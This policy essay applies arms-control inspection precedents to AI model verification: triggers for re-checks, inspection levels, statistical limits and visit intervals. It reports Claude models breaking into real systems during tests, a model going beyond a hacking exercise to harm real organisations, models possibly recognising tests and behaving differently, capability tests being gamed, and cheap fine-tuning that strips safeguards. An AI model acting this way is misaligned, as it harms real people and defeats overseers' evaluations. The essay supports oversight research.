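DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described in its 2025 paper on the R1 models how it trained an existing base model further by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored over 70% on a demanding American school mathematics competition, up from about 16%. The extra training took roughly 100,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what the company had used to train the base model, so a one-third test would not have counted R1-Zero as a new model.

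Other improvements are cheaper still. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where a technique involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

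New tools can greatly change a model's performance without further training. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on real faults in published software. When the model received the relevant files as text and had to write a correction in one attempt, it fixed 1.3% of the faults. With tools to search the files, edit them and run programs, it fixed 12.5%.

Removing a safeguard may take almost no compute. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with nearly any harmful request by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 cents.

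All these models are long out of date, and none of the studies measured help with weapons, so the figures cannot predict how much a particular update would add today. They do show that a small change in compute can greatly change what a model can or will do.

New START's treatment of bombers is a more useful precedent. An aircraft counted as a heavy bomber if its range exceeded 8,000 kilometres or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. A shorter-range aircraft could therefore qualify because of its equipment, even if its wings and engines were unchanged. Once one aircraft qualified, the rule applied to the whole type. Under a similar rule for AI, giving even one group of customers a tool that runs programs would trigger a re-check of the model with that tool.

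### A three-part trigger

A workable rule for AI could consider the size of a change, its kind, and its measured effect on the model's abilities. As with missiles, any one of these would be enough to make a new model. The thresholds below are only suggestions.

The size test would apply when further training uses more than 1% of the compute that went into the original model. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴. R1-Zero would easily have crossed it. The test would also catch much harmless work, such as training a model to write better Norwegian, and would miss many of the low-compute improvements that Davidson and colleagues describe. A lower threshold would catch more of those improvements, but also more harmless work. Developers could also stay under the threshold by using a stronger model to write training examples so good that the weaker model needs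 few of them. The count should therefore include the compute used to produce training data.

The kind test would be a list of changes that trigger a re-check however little compute they take. It might include:

- tools that let a model run programs or control laboratory equipment
- training on material about pathogens, explosives or breaking into networks
- looser safeguards
- permission for customers to fine-tune the model
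- publication of the weights

An inspector can usually establish whether such a change happened, which makes the list easier to enforce than a general duty to report "substantial" modifications. But as the Poseidon case showed, negotiators can list only the changes they have thought of, so the commission would need the power to add items without reopening the whole agreement.

Permission to fine-tune belongs on the list because thousands of customers may each train a private copy of a popular model. No inspectorate could examine every copy, and almost none of them would reach the EU's threshold. Inspectors could instead fine-tune one copy themselves to find out what a determined customer could turn the model into. That one test would cover the permission to fine-tune, and individual copies would need attention only if a customer used far more compute than the inspectors did.

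The capability test would compare the changed model directly with the one that inspectors last examined. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to measure such a change in behaviour, by comparing the models' ability profiles or by comparing their answers question by question. The study also considers indirect measures, such as the compute and data used in fine-tuning.

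The question-by-question comparison can find changes that don't show in a total score. Suppose two versions each answer 80 of 400 questions correctly, but only 50 of those questions are the same. The newer version then correctly answers 30 questions that the older one got wrong. Inspectors would want to know if most of those 30 concern one step in making a pathogen.

New START's reason for choosing 3% is helpful here, because an AI threshold also has to be larger than the measurement error. If a model answers 20% of 400 questions correctly, the standard error of that score is

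√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.8 points, so by the usual 95% standard, a difference of up to 5.5 points could be chance. Inspectors would need about 12,000 questions to detect a real change of one point. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the error somewhat. A short automatic test after each update could therefore catch large changes, but not small ones.

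A developer could also cheat on a capability test by training the model to answer the test questions badly. Missile inspections don't have this problem, because a missile's size can't be changed for an inspection. Keeping the questions secret would make such cheating harder. The size and kind tests also provide some protection, since they don't depend on how the model answers.

### Splitting one change into many

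Any threshold gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a company plans an improvement that needs 6% of the original compute. A single update of that size would trigger a full re-check, but twelve updates of 0.5% each would trigger none if the rule compares each version only with the one before. This can happen without bad faith, because many developers prefer frequent small updates anyway.

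Every change should be measured from the last full re-check. In the invented example below, the thresholds are 1% of compute and 5.5 points on a short test, and the model scored 20% at its last full re-check.

| Update | Added compute | Total added since full re-check | Test score | Change from previous version | Change since full re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 23% | +3 | +3 |
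| 2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 25% | +2 | +5 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 28% | +3 | **+8** |
| 4 | 0.3% | **1.2%** | 30% | +2 | **+10** |

No single update crosses either threshold. When the changes are added together, the third update triggers a re-check because of its score, and the fourth would have triggered one on compute alone.

New START's definition had the same protection, at least as the negotiators worded it. It compared a missile with declared types, not with variants of them. If a country widened a missile by 2.5% and later by another 2.5%, the result was about 5% wider than the declared type and therefore new. Anthropic's 2024 policy also had a cumulative element. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up since the last assessment.

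The same applies to tools. A developer might give a model access to stored files one month, a web browser the next and a payment account the month after. Each addition might look minor, but a model with all three could order supplies without a person's help. Inspectors should compare the model's full set of tools with the set it had at the last full re-check, rather than judge each addition separately.

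Only a full re-check should reset the running total to zero. If a shorter check could reset it, a developer could arrange one whenever the total approached the limit. Under this rule, even harmless maintenance will eventually trigger a full re-check. A model that receives 0.3% of additional training a month would need one in the fourth month, which might be too often for a small inspectorate. Negotiators could raise the size threshold and rely more on the other two tests.

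The count also has to include training done on copies of a model. A developer can make ten copies, train each on a different subject with 0.9% of the original compute, and average their weights into a single model that keeps some of what each copy learned. If the count included only one copy, it would come to 0.9% instead of the 9% used across all ten. The register entry for a combined model should therefore name every version that went into it.

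## What a re-check of an AI model consists of

When a change crosses one of these thresholds, inspectors must decide how much of their earlier work to repeat. In a records check, the lightest option, they only confirm that the running model is the one in the register. In a reduced re-check, they repeat the tests whose results the change is most likely to have affected. In a full re-check, they repeat the whole assessment. No inspectorate uses these three levels today, but outside testers already do much of this work at companies that let them in.

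### Records check

Inspectors begin by computing the fingerprint of the weights and comparing it with the one in the register. A model with 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 400 gigabytes, and an ordinary server can compute the fingerprint of a file that size in well under an hour. The inspectors also compare the model's tools and safety filters with the declared ones.

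A matching fingerprint shows that the right file is on the machine, but customers may be getting answers from a different one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the main difficulties in testing another country's models, because the tested code and weights must be the same as those in use. Inspectors could send the same fifty prompts to the public service and to the fingerprinted copy, with random variation switched off, and compare the answers.

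Some answers would still differ by a few words, because rounding errors depend on the type of chip and on how many requests a server handles at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control these differences. Without such controls, inspectors must allow for small differences, as they did when measuring the length of a missile. They would quickly detect a much smaller model by comparing answers, but might miss a copy with a few hours of extra training.

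Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident only because it was assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An inspectorate should therefore ask for all the records and choose for itself which ones to read.

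### Reduced re-check

Suppose the March assessment in the running example had 400 questions, 150 of them about breaking into networks. After the April training in programming, inspectors would repeat all 150, since programming skill helps with intrusion. They would also repeat 50 chosen at random from the other 250, which were about pathogens and explosives, in case the training had side effects.

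A random sample reliably finds broad changes but often misses narrow ones. If the new version has learned to answer 25 of those 250 questions, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it has learned to answer only five, the sample will miss all five about a third of the time. That would be serious if all five concerned the same difficult step in making a pathogen.

The March questions are little use for testing the model with its May tools. Inspectors need practical exercises instead, such as letting the model try to break into a simulated network. These take longer than questions, so testers repeat them fewer times. In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a hacking exercise 43 times with its cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of those attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment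 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

The model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could be between about 11% and 35%. If a later version misbehaved in five of 43 runs, it might be safer, or the difference might be due to chance. The case is also a warning about how to run such tests, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. This was its usual practice at the time, and it has since stopped.

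### Full re-check

In a full re-check, inspectors repeat every question and exercise with all the tools the model now has. They test it with its filters on, as customers use it, and with them off, because filters can fail. Specialists also question the model freely so that they can follow up on incomplete answers, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

Some assessments include an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another with only the internet. These trials vary widely in length. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. From June to August that year, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices did practical laboratory work. A planning exercise is much faster, but it can't show whether people could carry out the plan.

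Other assessments give some idea of the time and staff a re-check would take. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a four-week assessment window and covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. The team has six members and uses company hardware and office space, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026). At six people per company, an inspectorate covering ten developers would need 60 inspectors, less than a quarter of the number the IAEA has. Recruiting 60 people who know both frontier models and pathogens or warheads would be harder than paying their salaries.

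### Why a negative result is weaker than a weighed quantity of plutonium

An inspector can weigh a can of plutonium and analyse a sample to determine how much plutonium it contains, within a small and known error. A second inspector will get nearly the same figure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements of this kind. For example, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

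Testing a model is more like searching a house. Finding nothing is informative only if the search was good, and even a good search has a statistical limit. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% standard:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, a million similar attempts by the public would succeed 10,000 times.

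The calculation also assumes that inspectors are as good at drawing out the model's abilities as hostile users are. They may not be, particularly if they lack good tools, which made such a difference to GPT-4 Turbo. Inspectors can reduce this risk by using the best available scaffold and by fine-tuning a copy of the model on correct answers, which may bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss. A hostile user may still find abilities that inspectors missed, because inspectors have only weeks, while the user may have a year and may think of a better method.

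Tests can also become too easy. If a model gets nearly everything right, its score no longer shows how capable it is. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

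An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a can of plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. AISI and Anthropic both re-examined the hacking exercise in October 2026 and found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They disagreed about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might explain the improvement, or the newer models might have been better at noticing that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the good results are poor evidence of how those models behave with customers.

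Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Inspectors could make their tests look more like ordinary use, for instance by building them from real customers' conversations. That would help, but they could not be sure it had worked.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also argued in its report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. This danger is different from help with weapons, but outsiders have the same difficulty confirming that either risk is low, because the claim is negative and the company holds most of the evidence.

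In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section's argument on behalf of METR. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report, so it involved less than even a reduced re-check would. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither.

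Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

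An inspectorate should care about these grounds as much as the finding itself. If a finding depends on a model's limited abilities, it lapses when the developer trains a more capable model, even if every safeguard stays the same. A finding that depends on a filter can still hold for a more capable model, but not if the filter is weakened. The register should therefore record the grounds for each finding next to the date of the last check.

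In November, METR published a second review, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A developer that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold may therefore not notice when a re-check is due, even if it is right about the overall risk.

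### Assurance and secrecy

More access would have resolved some of METR's doubts, but access also has a downside. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI.

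If, on a scale of access from 0 to 10, the inspecting side needs at least 6 and the host will tolerate no more than 4, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer a working agreement to none. An AI developer acting as host worries about theft of the weights and about revealing how it trains its models. The inspectors also have secrets to protect, because a good set of questions about pathogens shows which steps its writers consider hardest, and a developer that has seen the questions can cheat on the test.

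Daley claims that better analysis increases both detection and exposure, because inspectors can learn more from the same access. Suppose new software lets inspectors recognise a secret training run from a data centre's power records alone, so that they need only 4 on the scale. The same software might also reveal the model's size and how efficiently the developer trains, and the host might then tolerate only 2, which leaves the gap as wide as before. If the host restricts access further, some uncertainty remains, and Daley expects domestic opponents of the agreement to use it to demand still more assurance.

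This argument comes from arms-control history, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. It is most convincing where inspectors take raw data home and can reanalyse it later with newer software. If they receive only an agreed answer, such as "same model" or "score below 20%", they have much less data to reanalyse.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that the conflict arises even when the two sides are on good terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish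 its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that they depended on redacted material. That may satisfy an American reader who trusts METR, but a rival government would probably want its own people to see the evidence.

### Testing without giving away secrets

The simplest solution is to test on the host's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. The METR team at Anthropic shows that this works at frontier scale today, and the chemical convention's managed-access rules, which let a host shield unrelated secrets, are a precedent. Scher and Thiergart point out that such physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. However, the host owns the machines and could tamper with the test.

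Supervised queries give the inspectors less, because they see only the model's answers. The host's staff ask the model the inspectors' questions while both sides watch. This also works today with a model of any size, but the host learns the questions. Inspectors could hide the important questions among decoys, or use each question only once.

To protect both sides, the host would load its model's weights and the inspectors would load their questions onto machines that both had examined. These machines would run only code that both had approved and release only the score. Some AI chips already have a sealed area for this purpose, called a trusted execution environment. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of such tests to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues list small, mutually secured computing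 clusters among what states still have to build. The method may therefore be good enough for a national regulator and a company, but rival governments could not yet rely on it.

One approach is a cryptographic proof that reveals only the result of the check. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

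*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and is made once per model. A single high-end chip then processes about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second. For 400 test questions of 1,024 tokens each, including the answers, the proofs would take about an hour to produce and less than two hours to check.

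Inspectors could therefore use such proofs on a sample today, at least for a model of that size and design. Proving every reply to every customer is not feasible for now, because the method needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as ordinary use. The developers also do not promise that their paper, their formally checked protocol and the running code match exactly. The proof covers only the identity of the model, so if the model deliberately gave a bad answer, FlashProve would only confirm that the answer came from that model.

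### Choosing the level

Inspectors could choose the level of re-check by asking whether the grounds for the last finding still hold. If nothing relevant has changed, a records check would be enough. If a change affects one part of the assessment and the old tests still suit that part, they would do a reduced re-check. They would do a full re-check if the model has crossed the size or capability threshold since the last full one, or if the change allows something that inspectors have never tested.

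| Event | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit, no declared change | Records check | The grounds still hold if the model is the same |
| April update, below both thresholds | Reduced re-check | Programming skill mainly affects the cyber questions |
| Browser and program-running machine added in May | Full re-check | In March, inspectors tested only a chat window |
| Looser filter for biology requests | Reduced re-check | Old questions suit the change; the weights are the same |
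| New base model | Full re-check | None of the old results apply |

An unexpected result should lead to a more thorough check. If a fingerprint doesn't match, inspectors run tests, and if a reduced re-check shows a larger change than chance would explain, they repeat the whole assessment.

According to METR's review, Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that its conclusion about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. An inspectorate could set such a scope itself and write it into the finding, so that the developer would know before starting an update which level of re-check to expect.

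The rule has three weaknesses. Inspectors have to guess which abilities a change will affect, and the random questions in a reduced re-check only partly protect against a wrong guess. If a full re-check takes a month and the developer makes a major change every month, the findings will always describe an older version, unless the developer delays its releases or the inspectors accept a less thorough re-check. A host with secrets to protect will also argue for the lowest level of re-check every time, because a full one exposes the most.

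METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than one-off checks of a single model at release. Such an assessment can cover internal models and how staff use them, which a re-check tied to one register entry would miss. But it would not show whether a recent update gave customers something dangerous, so an inspectorate would probably need re-checks of individual models as well.

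A more basic objection is that the tests may not be good enough to justify such elaborate procedures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of verifying and auditing AI companies has moved faster than the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. It is easier to test whether a model can help with weapons, because specialists can at least mark its answers right or wrong. But repeating a poor test in full only repeats its mistake, so inspectors should spend part of every full re-check on methods they did not use the time before.

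## Setting the interval for routine inspections

Routine inspections are meant to catch what developers do not report, and an agreement has to set how often they happen. Frequent inspections find problems sooner, but they take more of inspectors' time and disrupt the host's work. The IAEA has traditionally based the frequency on how dangerous the material is. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies partly on a weighted lottery, and New START had a fixed, negotiated quota.

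### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA wants to discover missing nuclear material before a state could make a bomb from it. It therefore needs to know how much of each material a bomb requires and how long it would take to make one.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for material lost in processing, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, mention that some experts think modern weapon designs need less material, which would be a reason to lower the significant quantities.

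Conversion time is the estimated time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The timeliness goals in the last column, which are the agency's targets for how soon it should detect a diversion, come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
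|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

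The conversion times are for the worst case, in which the state has already built any secret plants it needs, practised on substitute materials, and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Spent fuel takes longer to convert because the state must first separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste, and low-enriched uranium takes longest because it needs further enrichment.

By this reasoning, a month is too long for plutonium metal. A state that took 8 kilograms of it the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts almost three weeks before the next one. In a booklet on safeguards at nuclear plants, the IAEA (1985) said it chose such values by "technico-political judgement and consensus", and that the timeliness goals also reflected its resources.

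The timeliness goals are for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once. A state could instead take 700 grams of plutonium a month, which might be too little to distinguish from measurement error at each visit, and have 8.4 kilograms after a year. Inspectors look for such slow losses in the yearly stocktaking.

### Ceilings on inspection effort

Governments did not want the agency to decide alone how much inspection was enough. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and caps them in paragraphs 79 and 80. The text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

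The ceilings use a unit called the effective kilogram, which counts material more heavily the closer it is to bomb grade. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90% counts as 0.81 and a kilogram at 4% as 0.0016.

A plant with no more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material can receive at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants, the limit is set in inspector-days. An inspector-day is one person spending up to eight hours on site, and 300 inspector-days make an inspector-year. In the formulas for this limit, E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, in effective kilograms.

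| Plant | Yearly ceiling in inspector-days |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, but never below 450 |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E |

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It holds 250 kilograms and processes 400 kilograms (50 significant quantities) a year, so E is 400. The ceiling is 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year. The minimum of 450 matters only when E is below 225. The agency could send four inspectors for ten days every month, which takes 480 inspector-days, and keep the other 120 for the yearly stocktaking.

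A second plant makes 500 tonnes of ordinary power-reactor fuel a year from uranium enriched to 4%. By weight it handles more than a thousand times as much material as the first, but E is only 500,000 × 0.0016 = 800. Its ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 inspector-days.

Because the formula for sensitive plants uses a square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium gets only twice as much inspection. This limits the cost of inspecting very large plants. It also means that the largest plants get the least inspection per kilogram, even though a small percentage error in measuring their plutonium can conceal a bomb's worth.

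These are upper limits, and the agency may inspect less. Paragraph 81 lists what it should consider when deciding how much to inspect, including the form of the material and the quality of the state's own accounting. Inspectors must normally announce a routine visit at least 24 hours ahead at the more sensitive plants and at least a week ahead elsewhere, though the agreement also permits some unannounced visits.

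### From plants to whole countries

Until the 1990s, the agency inspected a given type of plant in nearly the same way in every country. This was fair, but it took up inspectors' time in countries that gave little cause for concern. Inspections also concentrated on declared plants, and Iraq had hidden its weapons programme elsewhere.

The agency's response began with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If the agency then finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. After that, it can inspect the declared plants less.

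The conversion time for spent fuel, one to three months to a bomb, assumes that the state already has a secret plant to extract the plutonium. If the agency has good evidence that no such plant exists, it can assume the state would have to build one first, which would give inspectors more time. Early rules for such states lengthened the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to twelve, and for fresh fuel containing plutonium from one month to three. Ending quarterly visits to ordinary power reactors saved several hundred inspector-days.

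The agency later dropped those uniform rules as well. It now analyses the routes by which each country could obtain material for a bomb, then draws up a plan for that country that sets where inspectors go and how often. Carlson and colleagues suggest basing the timing on how long a particular country, given its known skills and plants, would need to complete one of these routes. They would evaluate every country at least once a year but would not inspect every declared plant each year.

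In 2012 several governments complained that this flexibility to plan country by country could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions, and the argument went on for two years. In 2014 the agency's member states passed a resolution requiring the agency to stay within existing agreements and consult each country about its plan.

The agency also had a practical reason to limit inspection time. Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspecting a single plutonium plant up to the 600-day ceiling would have taken about 4% of that. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency made nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025.

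An AI inspectorate could make a similar bargain with developers. It might halve routine visits to a company that gave inspectors its internal test results and a full list of its models, and whose notices had proved accurate for two years. Competitors would complain about favouritism, as the governments did in 2012, so the agreement should state in advance what a company must do to get a longer interval. The bargain would be harder to justify between rival governments, since neither is likely to accept that the other has earned fewer visits.

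### Chemical plants

The chemical convention covers several thousand ordinary factories, too many to visit on a regular cycle, so it combines judgments of risk with random selection. For plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals with some commercial use, the OPCW sets the frequency of inspections according to the risk of the chemical, the site and the work done there. For plants that make mass-market chemicals such as phosgene, and for other plants that make organic chemicals in bulk, a computer program selects sites at random. Some sites have a higher chance of selection, partly because of what they make and partly to spread inspections fairly around the world.

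| Plant | Selection | Most visits per site | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous chemicals | By risk | 2 a year | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Mass-market chemicals such as phosgene | Weighted random | 2 a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Weighted random | 2 a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Each country also has a yearly cap on inspections of the two randomly selected groups. The cap is three inspections plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those groups, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections a year, an average of one per site every twelve or thirteen years. The cap reaches its maximum at 340 sites, so the average wait in a country with 1,000 sites is 50 years.

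Under a cap on inspections per country, the countries with the largest chemical industries face the least inspection per plant, although they have the most equipment that could serve a weapons programme. Such a cap would do more damage in an AI agreement, because the leading developers are concentrated in two countries. If an agreement needs a cap, it should apply to each developer or model.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, but a funding shortage now threatens its work. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million yearly budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The director-general told staff that operations would pause in December while the organisation took stock. Work to destroy banned munitions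 in Syria was also at risk. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

An inspectorate can therefore keep to its inspection interval only if its funding is reliable. If an AI inspectorate makes quarterly visits and has to skip one, that developer goes six months between inspections instead of three. If the inspectorate depends on one government for much of its budget, that government can also stop inspections without breaking the agreement, by withholding its contribution. Developers could instead fund the inspectorate by paying a fee for each registered model a year in advance.

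### New START's quota

New START's designers had a simpler task, because each side had only a few dozen places to inspect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the treaty replaced the nine types of inspection in its predecessor, START I, with two. Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections at places with only non-deployed items. With 18 visits a year and about 35 declared sites in Russia, the Americans could visit each site every two years on average.

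Short notice partly made up for the long gaps between inspections. The inspecting side announced its team 32 hours before arrival and named the site only after the team had landed. A base commander who had mounted extra warheads would have had little time to remove them.

The inspectors picked a missile to check against its declared number of warheads. The hosts then covered each warhead to hide its design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the purpose of these visits as deterrence, and the arithmetic supports that.

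Suppose one side has 300 missiles and has secretly added a warhead to 30 of them. If inspectors open ten missiles at random in a year, they have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 30. If only three missiles carry an extra warhead, the chance falls to about 10%. In practice both chances would be lower, since some of the ten yearly visits went to bomber bases.

Those odds were acceptable under New START, because three extra warheads hardly matter when the limit is 1,550, and an attempt to gain a real advantage would have involved many missiles. AI inspectors can't assume that a significant violation would involve many models, because a single model without safeguards could do serious harm.

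### Three inspections or seven

A quota also has to satisfy politicians. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions, but analysts could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors.

The United States at first asked for as many as 20 inspections a year. In December 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. By February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven, partly because seismology had improved, but the two sides could not agree on a number. In August they signed a treaty that needed no inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal.

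Neither three nor seven visits a year had a firm technical basis. If instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, three visits would cover 4% of them and seven would cover 10%. The inspecting side would have improved its odds of catching a test by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but nobody could show that seven visits would deter a secret test and three would not.

The number of inspections mattered more in domestic politics. President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as potential spies. He also believed American officials had told the Soviets that three would be enough, which those officials denied, and he had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three.

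Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they begin with the number of visits. They would do better to agree first on how long a violation may go undetected, and then calculate how many visits that requires. A government could still reject the result, but it would have to say how long a delay in detection it would accept.

### How long a violation lasts before inspectors find it

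Suppose inspectors visit every T days, and each visit has a probability p of finding a violation that is under way. On average they will need 1/p visits to find it. If the violation begins at a random time, the first visit comes after T/2 days on average, and each further visit adds T days:

average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A developer that knows the schedule can begin a violation just after a visit. The first chance to catch it then comes T days later, and the average delay before detection is T/p days.

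| Days between visits (T) | Chance of detection per visit (p) | Delay after a random start | Delay after a start just after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 22.5 days | 37.5 days |
| 90 | 0.8 | 67.5 days | 112.5 days |
| 365 | 0.8 | 274 days | 456 days |
| 45 | 0.4 | 90 days | 112.5 days |

In the last row, inspectors make hurried visits, coming twice as often as on the quarterly schedule but with half the chance of noticing a violation each time. They do no better against a developer that plans around the visits, and on average they take longer to find a violation that starts at a random time. An inspectorate with a fixed staff should therefore make more visits only if it can keep them thorough.

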